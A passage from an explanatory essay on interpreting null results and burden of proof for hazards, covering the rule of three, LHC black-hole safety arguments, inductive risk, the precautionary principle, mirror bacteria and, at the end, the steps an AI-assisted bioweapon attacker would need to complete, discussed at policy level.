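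The same mistake can affect decisions about hazards. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* criticises an experiment on salmon by Polinski and colleagues, which bore on whether a virus called PRV threatens wild salmon in the Pacific. The experimenters rejected all three of their hypotheses about how fighting off a virus might harm the fish because the results were not significant.

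A confidence interval makes the mistake easier to spot. *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) discusses a trial of surgery to remove children's adenoids. The researchers concluded that the operation was not effective against further ear infections, but their 95% confidence interval included an absolute reduction in risk of 18%, or 18 fewer patients with further infections in every 100. Many parents would want to know about a possible benefit of that size before deciding against the operation.

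An ordinary significance test checks only whether the data would be surprising if the true effect were zero. It can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in its favour, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*. One alternative he recommends is the equivalence test. Researchers first choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. They then assume that the true effect is at least that large, and may claim equivalence only if the data would be surprising under that assumption.

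Researchers often check whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. Suppose they decide that a change of 10 percentage points in the rate of abnormal liver tests would matter. In the trial with 100 people per group, the 90% interval runs from about −6 to +14 points, so the compound fails because it might still raise the rate by more than 10 points. If the trial had 1,000 people per group, with 210 abnormal results in the group that took the compound and 200 in the other group, the interval would run from about −2 to +4 points and the compound would pass.

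The method's weakness is that its result depends on the chosen margin. With a margin of 20 points, even the small trial would have passed, so a manufacturer that chooses the margin after seeing the data can make almost anything look harmless. Researchers therefore need to choose the margin beforehand and explain why an effect smaller than that would not matter. This matters for the 2025 laboratory trial of AI assistance, which found no significant difference on its main measure.

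Other researchers use Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios that average over all the effect sizes a hypothesis allows. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* treats a factor below 1/3 for an effect as evidence of absence and a factor near 1 as absence of evidence. Both kinds of null result occur in the literature. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* covers 43 null results from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The evidence for no effect was strong on average, so dismissing every null result as absence of evidence would discard a good deal of information. The strength of the evidence varied greatly, however, and was generally greater in larger studies.

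### No failures in *n* trials

Many safety tests have no comparison group. Engineers run a machine many times and count the failures, and often there are none. If the true rate of failure is *p* per trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

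(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 60 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 4.9%, at 95% confidence. Here, "95% confidence" means that at any higher rate, 60 trials would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 4.9% may be different, because it also depends on how likely each rate was before the trials.

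Engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and about three million to exclude a rate of 1 in a million. Rates this low can still matter if enough people face the hazard. Suppose 3,000 people take a new medicine in clinical trials and none has liver failure. The true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, and if a million people then take the medicine, 1,000 of them could have liver failure.

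The rule also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10% after 60 trials with no observed failures. The trials must resemble real use as well, because a machine that never fails in a warm laboratory may fail on a frosty morning.

Trials alone cannot rule out a rare catastrophe, because nobody can run 30,000 trials if each takes a year or if a single failure could kill thousands of people. Ruling out such a hazard requires other evidence, such as a theory of how the mechanism would work or a record of similar events in nature.

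### Claims that survive every null result

A test of a claim is useless if the people who make the claim can reconcile it with any result. In *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, Kipping and Wright (2023) discuss this problem in searches for life beyond Earth. They say aliens have "unbounded avoidance capacity" because whenever a search fails, someone can reply that the aliens were too elusive or too advanced for it. For example, if a survey finds no organisms on the surface of Mars, someone can reply that they could live deep underground.

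In Kipping and Wright's model, a researcher examines a series of targets, such as planets, and an unknown fraction of them has what the researcher is looking for. The claim is that this fraction is above zero, and the model treats every fraction from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. One null result from a test with power *w* multiplies the odds on the claim by 1 − *w*/2. Even a null result from a perfect test only halves the odds, since life could exist on some planets but not on the one the researcher examined. As the power approaches zero, the multiplier approaches 1, so a null result barely changes the odds.

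Kipping and Wright call a test with no power "impotent". If aliens could evade any search, every search for them would be impotent. Assuming they are only somewhat evasive does not help much, because nobody can estimate a search's power without knowing how evasive the aliens are.

After *n* null results from a perfect test, the multiplier is 1/(*n* + 1). A researcher who began with even odds would need nine null results to reach odds of ten to one against the claim. One who began at ten to one in favour would need 99 to reach those odds against it, and no number would change the mind of a researcher who began completely certain.

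Nine seems very few compared with the rule of three, which is more cautious. Under that rule, a rate as high as 28% is still compatible with nine clean trials. The difference comes from the assumption that all fractions are equally likely. Most of those fractions are large, and nine null results are strong evidence against large fractions. That assumption is a poor starting point for a danger that people expect to be rare if it exists at all, and nine null results would prove much less about such a danger.

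Claims about hazards can become just as hard to refute. Suppose the detector stays silent on a calm night, and the tenant then says that gas comes in only when the wind is from the east. She may be right, since wind can affect a chimney, but she should be less confident in this claim than she was in the original one. If her original 30% was 20% for a leak in any weather and 10% for a leak only in an east wind, a silent night with a perfect detector removes the 20%. With 70% originally assigned to no leak, the probability of a leak in an east wind is now 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.70), or 12.5%. If the detector is also silent in an east wind and she adds another condition, even less of the original probability will remain.

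This is why someone who makes a claim should state in advance what result would count against it, which commits them to an estimate of the test's power. Otherwise, they can easily decide after seeing the result that the test was never sensitive enough. If the tenant had agreed beforehand that the detector would catch 90% of leaks, she would need an independent reason, such as a flat battery, to say afterwards that it would have caught only 10%. She could still revise her claim, but the revised claim would need its own test.

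People who deny a hazard should make the same commitment. A landlord who dismisses every alarm as a fault in the detector has made his view impossible to test. Kipping and Wright describe a similar problem for those who believe in aliens, since sufficiently advanced aliens could explain any observation. They suggest looking instead for observations that known processes not involving aliens cannot explain. But a positive result would then no longer establish that aliens exist, because an undiscovered natural process might be responsible.

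### Black holes and old stars

In 2008 physicists were about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva. Some people feared that its collisions would create microscopic black holes, which might sink into the Earth and consume it. Physicists could not measure this risk through repeated trials, because a single disaster would destroy the Earth. They had to exclude the mechanism using theory and existing evidence from nature.

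The LHC could make black holes only if gravity is much stronger at very short distances than it appears, as in some theories with extra dimensions of space. Even then, physicists expect such black holes to evaporate almost instantly, by a process Stephen Hawking predicted. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) considered the arguments for evaporation very strong, but they assumed that it does not happen and asked what stable black holes would do.

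The Earth has survived being hit by cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, at higher energies than the LHC's collisions. This survival could count as a failed search for a way that black holes made at the LHC might harm the Earth, but the search might have missed the mechanism even if it existed. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move extremely fast and might pass straight through the planet, whereas one made at the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it.

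Giddings and Mangano could close this gap quickly for electrically charged black holes, which lose energy as they pass through matter. They calculated that the Earth would stop the lighter ones, and the Sun would stop any heavier ones that the LHC could make. Since the Earth and the Sun have both lasted billions of years, charged black holes pose no danger.

A neutral black hole would interact with matter only through gravity, and even the Sun might not stop it. Giddings and Mangano therefore studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, the very dense remains of dead stars. Neutron stars are denser, but they were not decisive. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the dispute, explains that their strong magnetic fields could slow incoming cosmic rays so much that the collisions would have less energy than those at the LHC. White dwarfs can have the same problem, but Giddings and Mangano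 identified eight whose mass, magnetic field and age made them suitable.

The last step was to show that the argument covered every version of the theory. The versions differ in the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger short-range form to the familiar one. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to destroy it before the solar system reached the end of its natural life. If the distance is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. Together, these arguments cover every possible distance, and both apply between about 1.5 and 20 nanometres.

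Giddings and Mangano chose the assumption least favourable to safety wherever they were uncertain. For example, they assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

The white dwarfs provide a much more powerful test than any series of laboratory trials could, because these stars would almost certainly be gone if the dangerous versions of the theory were true. But nobody can check this test by dropping a black hole into a white dwarf, the way the engineer can check his detector by exposing it to gas. The test's power comes from a long calculation about cosmic rays, gravity and the interior of stars, so the conclusion is only as reliable as that calculation.

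### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this the basis of a general objection. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

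P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second part of the formula is then one in a million, which makes the total about 1,000 times the report's own figure. Almost all of that total comes from the possibility of a mistake. The correction matters only when the reported risk is very small, since adding one in a million to a risk of 10% makes no practical difference.

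A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may be more reliable than biomedicine, but it has had serious failures. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the bomb's designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

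A closer example is an earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. Before it opened, physicists considered whether it might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, but the argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

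Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the collider's safety case five years after the machine had started. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions. But people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so they would observe this even if most planets had been destroyed. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the problem, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which still supported the conclusion that the collider was safe.

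Ord and colleagues calculated how low the LHC's risk would have to be to count as acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), the chance that the safety argument was flawed and disaster followed, P(X | not A) × P(not A), would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume such a low figure without a substantial argument, and they called for further analysis.

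Very small probability estimates do not overcome this objection. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence in its conclusion, so the figure can only be a probability that assumes the physics is right.

A better reply concerns P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. If a safety argument is flawed, people should return to what they should have believed without it, and in this case they had strong reasons to expect no disaster. For a disaster to happen, gravity would have to be unusually strong at short distances, Hawking's prediction that black holes evaporate would have to be wrong, and black holes would still have to lose their electric charge. Giddings and Mangano found it very hard to think of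 consistent physics in which the last two could both be true. These reasons do not prove that P(X | not A) is below 0.15%, but they are the kind of argument that Ord and colleagues asked for.

Using separate arguments also reduces the chance that all of them fail. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for this, since the work on stars matters only if the arguments about evaporation and electric charge both fail. Three independent arguments, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, would all be flawed only one time in a billion. Real arguments are rarely so independent, because they may rely on the same theory or have been checked by the same people. A one in 100,000 chance of a mistake common to all three would be 10,000 times greater than the one in a billion chance of three independent flaws.

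Critics can also say that the objection proves too much, since it would seem to forbid dropping a pencil, which nobody can be completely certain will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two possibilities cancel out. This is Hansson's test of alternative effects in another form. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) considers a similar worry about tiny probabilities of enormous harm. He concedes that the worry is reasonable and answers that people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise concern about a risk. He also thinks that experts who dismiss a catastrophic risk should estimate the chance that they are wrong.

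Ord and colleagues applied this to their own work. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and the report's figure of one in a billion should be accepted, and a 10% chance that they are right and the risk is one in a million. The overall probability is then about one in ten million, or 100 times the report's figure.

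## Who should carry the burden, and how strong the proof must be

After a quiet night with a good detector, the engineer put the chance of gas in the tenant's bedroom at about 4%. The tenant should believe the mechanism is about that likely, but what she should do tonight also depends on how disruptive the remedy is. If she has a spare room, she should probably sleep there, because moving is easy and carbon monoxide could kill her. If the only remedy is to rip out the heating in midwinter, she might reasonably wait for a second night of readings, even though the probability is the same.

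People who argue about hazards often confuse the question of whether a danger is real with the question of whether to take precautions against it. A precaution can be worthwhile even when the evidence for the danger is weak, but that doesn't make the danger more likely to be real. Philosophers disagree about whether scientists can keep the two questions fully separate.

### Inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make ethical judgments as part of their scientific work. No evidence ever makes a hypothesis certain, so to accept one, a scientist has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, so this decision is an ethical judgment. For example, scientists should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient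 than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before the first atomic explosion, that no uncontrollable chain reaction would follow, and why they had thought they were sure enough.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require ethical judgments. He concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses, and should instead report probabilities and let other people decide what to do.

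Jeffrey imagined that scientists test a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and find no active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence may be strong enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will fail one of them. Always applying the child's standard would be too strict for the monkey. If the scientist reports a probability, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own standard.

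Rudner had anticipated this objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 97%, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that his view had serious difficulties. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for instance, present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

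Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, strengthened the case for Rudner's conclusion by examining decisions scientists make long before they report anything. Her main example was a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review disagreed about how to classify some growths, so they voted, and an article about the review described four votes out of seven as a consensus.

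Treating every doubtful growth as harmless will miss some cancers and may lead regulators to allow too much dioxin, but treating them all as cancer will exaggerate the danger and may make industry pay for unnecessary controls. The choice affected regulation when Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 review. Hiding which slides came from dosed rats would normally reduce the problem, but here the higher doses had caused other liver damage that the pathologists could see. Any probability of cancer calculated from this study therefore depends on the pathologists' choices.

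Douglas argues that how harmful each error would be can affect how much evidence scientists demand, but that a good or bad consequence is never evidence that a hypothesis is true or false.

Her argument shows that Jeffrey's division of labour cannot be complete, but his worry about mixing values into findings is still serious. Suppose a pathologist, a toxicologist and a regulator each double the estimate of a risk to be on the safe side. The final estimate is eight times what the evidence supports, and a minister who adds another safety margin has no way of knowing this. Scientists can avoid much of the problem by reporting the result both ways, once with the doubtful growths counted as cancer and once without.

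Scientists who advise policymakers cannot avoid all value judgments. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) accepts that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for these scientists, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. For example, an adviser who must choose between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" has to decide which mistake would be worse.

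### When a precaution is worth its cost

The costs of error matter when deciding what to do, and simple algebra shows how. Suppose a precaution costs *C* whether or not the hazard is real. If the mechanism operates, the loss without the precaution is *L*. The precaution prevents a fraction *r* of that loss. Let *p* again be the probability that the mechanism operates.

Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, people pay *C* and still face the part of the loss that the precaution does not prevent, so the expected total is *C* + (1 − *r*)*pL*. The precaution is worthwhile if the second amount is smaller than the first:

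*C* + (1 − *r*)*pL* < *pL*

This simplifies to *C* < *rpL*, and therefore to:

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

If the precaution costs 1, the possible loss is 10,000 and the precaution prevents half of it, the threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 1 in 5,000. Any unit works as long as *C* and *L* are both measured in it.

Jeffrey used the same reasoning to explain Socrates' remark that people should look for knowledge even if they might never find any. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking for it, the search is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 1,000.

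The threshold depends heavily on the cost and effectiveness of the precaution. The table keeps the possible loss at 10,000.

| Cost of the precaution | Share of the loss it prevents | Worthwhile if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 50% | 2% |
| 4,000 | 50% | 80% |
| 6,000 | 50% | Never worthwhile |

These thresholds have little to do with the 95% standard that scientists often use. The engineer's 4% was low enough to exclude the mechanism at that standard, but it is 200 times the threshold in the first row. A cheap precaution can therefore make sense after scientists have excluded a mechanism by their usual standard, and an expensive one can be a mistake even when the mechanism is more likely than not.

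The formula requires a probability, and "not excluded" does not give one. An adviser who uses the phrase will often have no estimate. The probability might be 1 in 10, which would make the cheap precaution in the first row an obvious choice, or 1 in 10 million, which would make it a waste.

A rough probability range is often enough to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile. If experts agree that the probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, then anywhere in that range the precaution in the first row is worthwhile and the one that costs 4,000 is not. If the range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, it includes the 1 in 5,000 threshold, so it may be better to pay for more research before deciding.

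Some decision rules don't use probabilities. The minimax rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the first row, the worst outcome is a loss of 10,000 without the precaution and 5,001 with it, so the rule favors the precaution even if the chance of harm is one in a trillion. It would still do so if the precaution cost 4,999. Jeffrey called the rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", since people who follow it act as if nature were an opponent trying to hurt them. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right but said nobody had explained when.

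### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting on dangers that are still scientifically uncertain. Under weak versions, uncertainty does not justify inaction. The best known is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted by governments at a 1992 United Nations conference. When the environment faces serious or permanent harm, it bars governments from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify postponing cost-effective measures. This lowers the standard of proof for action, but governments can still reject a measure as too expensive because the rule covers only "cost-effective" ones.

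Strong versions of the precautionary principle also set out what should happen when the evidence is uncertain and who bears the burden of proof. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) says that when the possible harmful effects of activities are not fully understood, those activities "should not proceed". A 1998 conference of environmentalists at Wingspread, in the United States, called for precautionary measures even if science has not fully established some cause-and-effect relationships. Its statement added that "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public", should bear the burden of proof. EU law on food additives, which ended the use of titanium dioxide in food, places a similar burden on producers.

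The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids the very precautions it seems to require. Suppose a regulator keeps a new medicine off the market until the manufacturer proves it safe. Some patients whom the medicine would have saved may die in the meantime. The delay could therefore also cause serious harm, and nobody has proved it safe. Applied consistently, the principle forbids both approving the medicine and delaying it. Sunstein thought people miss this because they notice some risks and overlook others.

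The philosopher Neil Manson objected that the precautionary principle can apply too easily. *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) divides each version into a condition about how bad the damage would be, a condition about how much people know, and a remedy. If the damage must be catastrophic but need only be possible, almost any activity meets both conditions, and so does the remedy itself. Manson compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. A standard reply is that some other god might punish that belief. Similarly, a merely possible catastrophe from an activity can be answered with a merely possible catastrophe from the remedy.

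Daniel Steel, also a philosopher, defended the principle against both objections in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires the danger to be scientifically plausible, which excludes merely imagined catastrophes. He also requires the precaution to be proportionate, by which he means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it because of its own dangers. Efficiency requires choosing the less costly of the consistent precautions.

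Suppose a new medicine could plausibly cause liver failure in a few patients, while the disease it treats kills thousands. A rule strict enough to keep the medicine off the market would also forbid delaying its sale, because patients could die of the disease in the meantime, so the rule fails the test of consistency. Selling the medicine while monitoring patients' livers might pass that test.

With these conditions, Steel answers Sunstein's charge that the principle always contradicts itself and Manson's charge that anything can trigger it. People can still disagree a great deal about which dangers are plausible and how bad they would be, and they have to settle both questions to apply the conditions. If an activity and a ban on it could both plausibly lead to catastrophe, the principle may support neither, and decision-makers must again compare probabilities as best they can. But where nobody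 can estimate a probability, Steel's version at least offers a way to dismiss some precautions and keep others.

### Reasons for giving someone the burden

A common view is that people who create a hazard should have to produce the evidence that it is acceptable. On this view, the landlord should pay for the engineer because he installed the boiler. This works less well when several people contribute to the harm. If an attacker misused an AI model, its developer would have supplied some of the knowledge, but the attacker would have chosen to use it.

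Another reason is that a company that profits from a product can use the profits to pay for tests. If it did not have to pay, it could also make money from other people not knowing the product's risks. But the company has an incentive to find nothing wrong. Dow Chemical's own toxicologists ran the main dioxin study, and the paper industry asked for the review that led Maine to relax its rules. Neither was necessarily wrong, but the incentive is a good reason to make companies pay for tests without letting them choose who interprets the results.

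Who should carry the burden also depends on who has the evidence. A manufacturer with worrying test results gains by withholding them if critics have to prove that its product is dangerous, but loses by withholding them if it has to prove the product is safe. However, the developer of a product doesn't always have the most evidence. For example, a government's intelligence services may know much more than an AI developer about who wants to make a biological weapon.

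The cost of testing is often a reason to put the burden on the manufacturer. Douglas cites a cost of roughly $3 million for a two-year cancer study of 200 rats. A chemical company can afford that but a family living near its factory cannot, so if the family had the burden, the question might never be answered. Even a $3 million study would not provide certainty, because a study with 50 rats at each dose cannot detect a rise of one percentage point in the cancer rate.

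Perhaps the best reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take a step is that the step may be irreversible. This reason applies even if that person is blameless and will make no money from it. A regulator who wrongly delays a product can approve it next year, but may be unable to undo the approval of something that spreads by itself. Delay can also be irreversible, as when a patient dies waiting for a medicine.

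When these reasons point to different people, the legal distinction between the two burdens is useful. People who fear a hazard can reasonably bear the burden of production, which means describing a plausible route to the harm and giving some evidence for it. Once they have, the burden of persuasion can pass to whoever wants to go ahead. This keeps critics from stopping a project with an invented danger, while still requiring its supporters to do more than point out that nobody has looked for a real one. The strength of evidence required from supporters should depend on the costs, as in the formula above.

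### Can anyone prove that AI is safe?

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) places the whole burden of proof on AI developers. He argues that, like the makers of any other product, they should have to show that their AI will be safe and secure, whatever it can do, however it learns or users customise it, and wherever and for however long they use it.

Yampolskiy himself calls this "a very high standard to meet". He compares it to proving that a particular pit bull is safe around everyone, which he says people have long known to be impractical, and he expects it to be even harder for a system much more capable than a dog. The best he hopes for is to show "some non-zero probability of safe behavior". He therefore gives developers a duty he thinks they cannot fulfil, while the most he hopes to show is true of almost any system, however dangerous.

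Some negatives can be proved, so a developer would be wrong to object that nobody can meet this demand simply because it asks for proof of a negative. A builder can show that gas does not come through a chimney full of concrete, and Giddings and Mangano made a powerful case that the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth. Both were possible because there was a specific mechanism to exclude. Yampolskiy's demand, however, covers every kind of harm in every situation, including those nobody has thought of yet, and no set of tests could cover them all.

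The comparison with other products also suggests a more modest demand. Drug regulators ask a manufacturer to show that a medicine is safe for particular uses at particular doses, not for any purpose at any dose, and they weigh the remaining risks against the benefits. An AI developer could similarly have to show, to a stated standard, that a given model with given safeguards does not make a particular harm much more likely. The developer might fail to show this, but it would know what evidence to look for.

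If no evidence could meet a burden of proof, giving someone that burden amounts to a ban. A ban may be justified if the possible loss is large enough, but its supporters should defend it as a ban, including its drawbacks, rather than present it as a test that somebody might pass.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued for something close to a ban on mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Existing life could not evolve into one, so scientists would have to make it in a laboratory. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, estimated that making one was probably at least ten years away and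 would require large investments and major technical advances.

Adamala and colleagues are concerned because many natural defences against bacteria depend on the shape of molecules. The immune systems of humans, animals and plants might respond only weakly to a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaches in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply and kill their host. The researchers wrote that they "cannot rule out" a mirror bacterium that spreads through many ecosystems and causes lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

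They based those words on evidence as well as a lack of knowledge. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist the processing that helps the immune system recognise an invader, and do not reliably cause the body to make antibodies. This puts the mechanism under "some steps demonstrated" on the earlier scale. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, since that would require a mirror bacterium. Most of the 38 were sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

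Scientists usually put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict research. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria instead recommended that nobody create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers", and that funders refuse to support attempts. In The Scientist's article *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some of them described themselves as "passionate defenders" of scientific freedom who were making an exception.

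The strongest reason for the exception is that the harm would be irreversible. Adamala and colleagues thought that once mirror bacteria had spread, no treatment or other countermeasure could reach enough of the natural world to stop them. They did not trust containment either, because laboratories have accidents, and even if scientists engineered a mirror bacterium to survive only in the laboratory, someone else could remove that safeguard.

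The precaution also seems to have few drawbacks. Mirror molecules may be useful as drugs, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended no new restrictions on most research into such molecules, though they did want to stop people from making sets of components that would come close to a living mirror cell. If the possible harm from mirror bacteria is a million times the harm from the ban, and the ban would prevent half of it, the ban is justified when the probability of that harm is above 1 in 500,000. The statement gives no probability, but many people who think the danger unlikely would still put it above that. The proposal also does unusually well on Hansson's test of alternative causes, since mirror bacteria could not appear unless somebody made them.

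Parts of this argument remain uncertain. Mirror bacteria might compete poorly with ordinary ones because some nutrients would have the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues accept this disadvantage but think the lack of predators could make up for it. Nobody has settled which effect would be larger. British scientific advisers have also pointed out that mirror molecules might make some ways of infecting ordinary cells harder, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article from kz24.news. But bacteria facing almost no immune response might not need those ways, according to the statement.

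Some scientists worry more about the precaution's effect on research. The biochemist Sven Klussmann, quoted in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, said that the risks were worth considering but that "we should not restrict research too early". Zhu (2025), in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, called for an effort to bridge the divergent views. Zhu, who works on mirror-image molecules, suggests they could lead to enzymes that break down plastic, according to Smithsonian magazine, but he warns that some of the molecules could be toxic or become pollutants. If restrictions spread to this kind of research and cost 1,000 times as much as in the example above, the threshold would rise from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 500, and a rough guess at the probability would no longer be good enough.

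So far, researchers have largely followed the recommendation. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the signatories do not believe that anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria, and some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. A later joint statement, quoted by Think Global Health, kept the same burden of proof, saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks.

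The focus has since shifted to making the restriction last. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommended that the United States begin work on legislation and treaties, because these take a long time, and that it treat countermeasures only as a limited fallback. In October 2026 three researchers proposed a way to detect mirror life with fluorescent dyes, according to News Maven's *Would you know how to distinguish a “mirror” cell from a normal*, but they have not shown that it works.

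The warning may have less independent support than the number of meetings and statements suggests. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which the signatories convene meetings, also asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject in September 2025. Smith's slides for that workshop, *Opening remarks* (2025), cite a 1992 letter to *Science* that had already warned that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life. The detailed analysis in 2024 strengthened the case much more than repeating the warning could have.

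The statement also leaves the standard of proof vague because it does not define "compelling evidence". It should be possible to set a more specific standard without building a mirror bacterium. For example, researchers could study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, as Adamala and colleagues suggest. If immune systems responded strongly, one important step in the mechanism would look much less likely. Those who want the ban could state in advance how strong and widespread that response would have to be to change their minds.

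## Which step is supposed to stop an AI-assisted attacker

Nobody yet knows how to make a mirror bacterium, so that route to disaster is blocked for now at its first step. Many people who doubt that AI will help a beginner make a biological weapon think the beginner would be stopped at a later step, the laboratory work, because a model can explain it but somebody still has to do it.

An attacker has to complete five broad steps: form and keep the intention to cause mass harm, plan the attack, obtain materials and equipment, do the hands-on work of making the weapon, and release it where it will reach people. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) call such a sequence the "biorisk chain" in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*.

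### Why one closed step is enough

Someone who claims the mechanism operates has to show that an attacker with AI can complete every step, while a sceptic only has to identify one necessary step that attackers cannot complete and that AI does not make easier.

The sceptic's task is harder in another respect, because the sceptic has to show that every route to an attack includes a step that would stop the attacker, while the proponent has to find only one route that doesn't.

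A sceptic can rely on a step to stop an attacker only if the harm requires that step and the attacker has no way around it. Armies want weapons that they can store and use predictably, so some of the work that delayed military programmes may be unnecessary for someone who just wants to cause a disaster. An attacker who lacks laboratory skills might get around that obstacle by recruiting someone who has them, although every extra person could report the plot.

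The step that is supposed to stop an attacker also has to stay hard. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced test questions about dangerous knowledge, argues that automation, outsourcing and amateur laboratories may make it easier to get materials and equipment, which some critics consider the "true" bottleneck. It adds that some kinds of knowledge can help people get past this step. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, which is sceptical of the more alarming claims, accepts that robots and automated laboratories could reduce the skill an attacker needs.

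### The arithmetic of five steps

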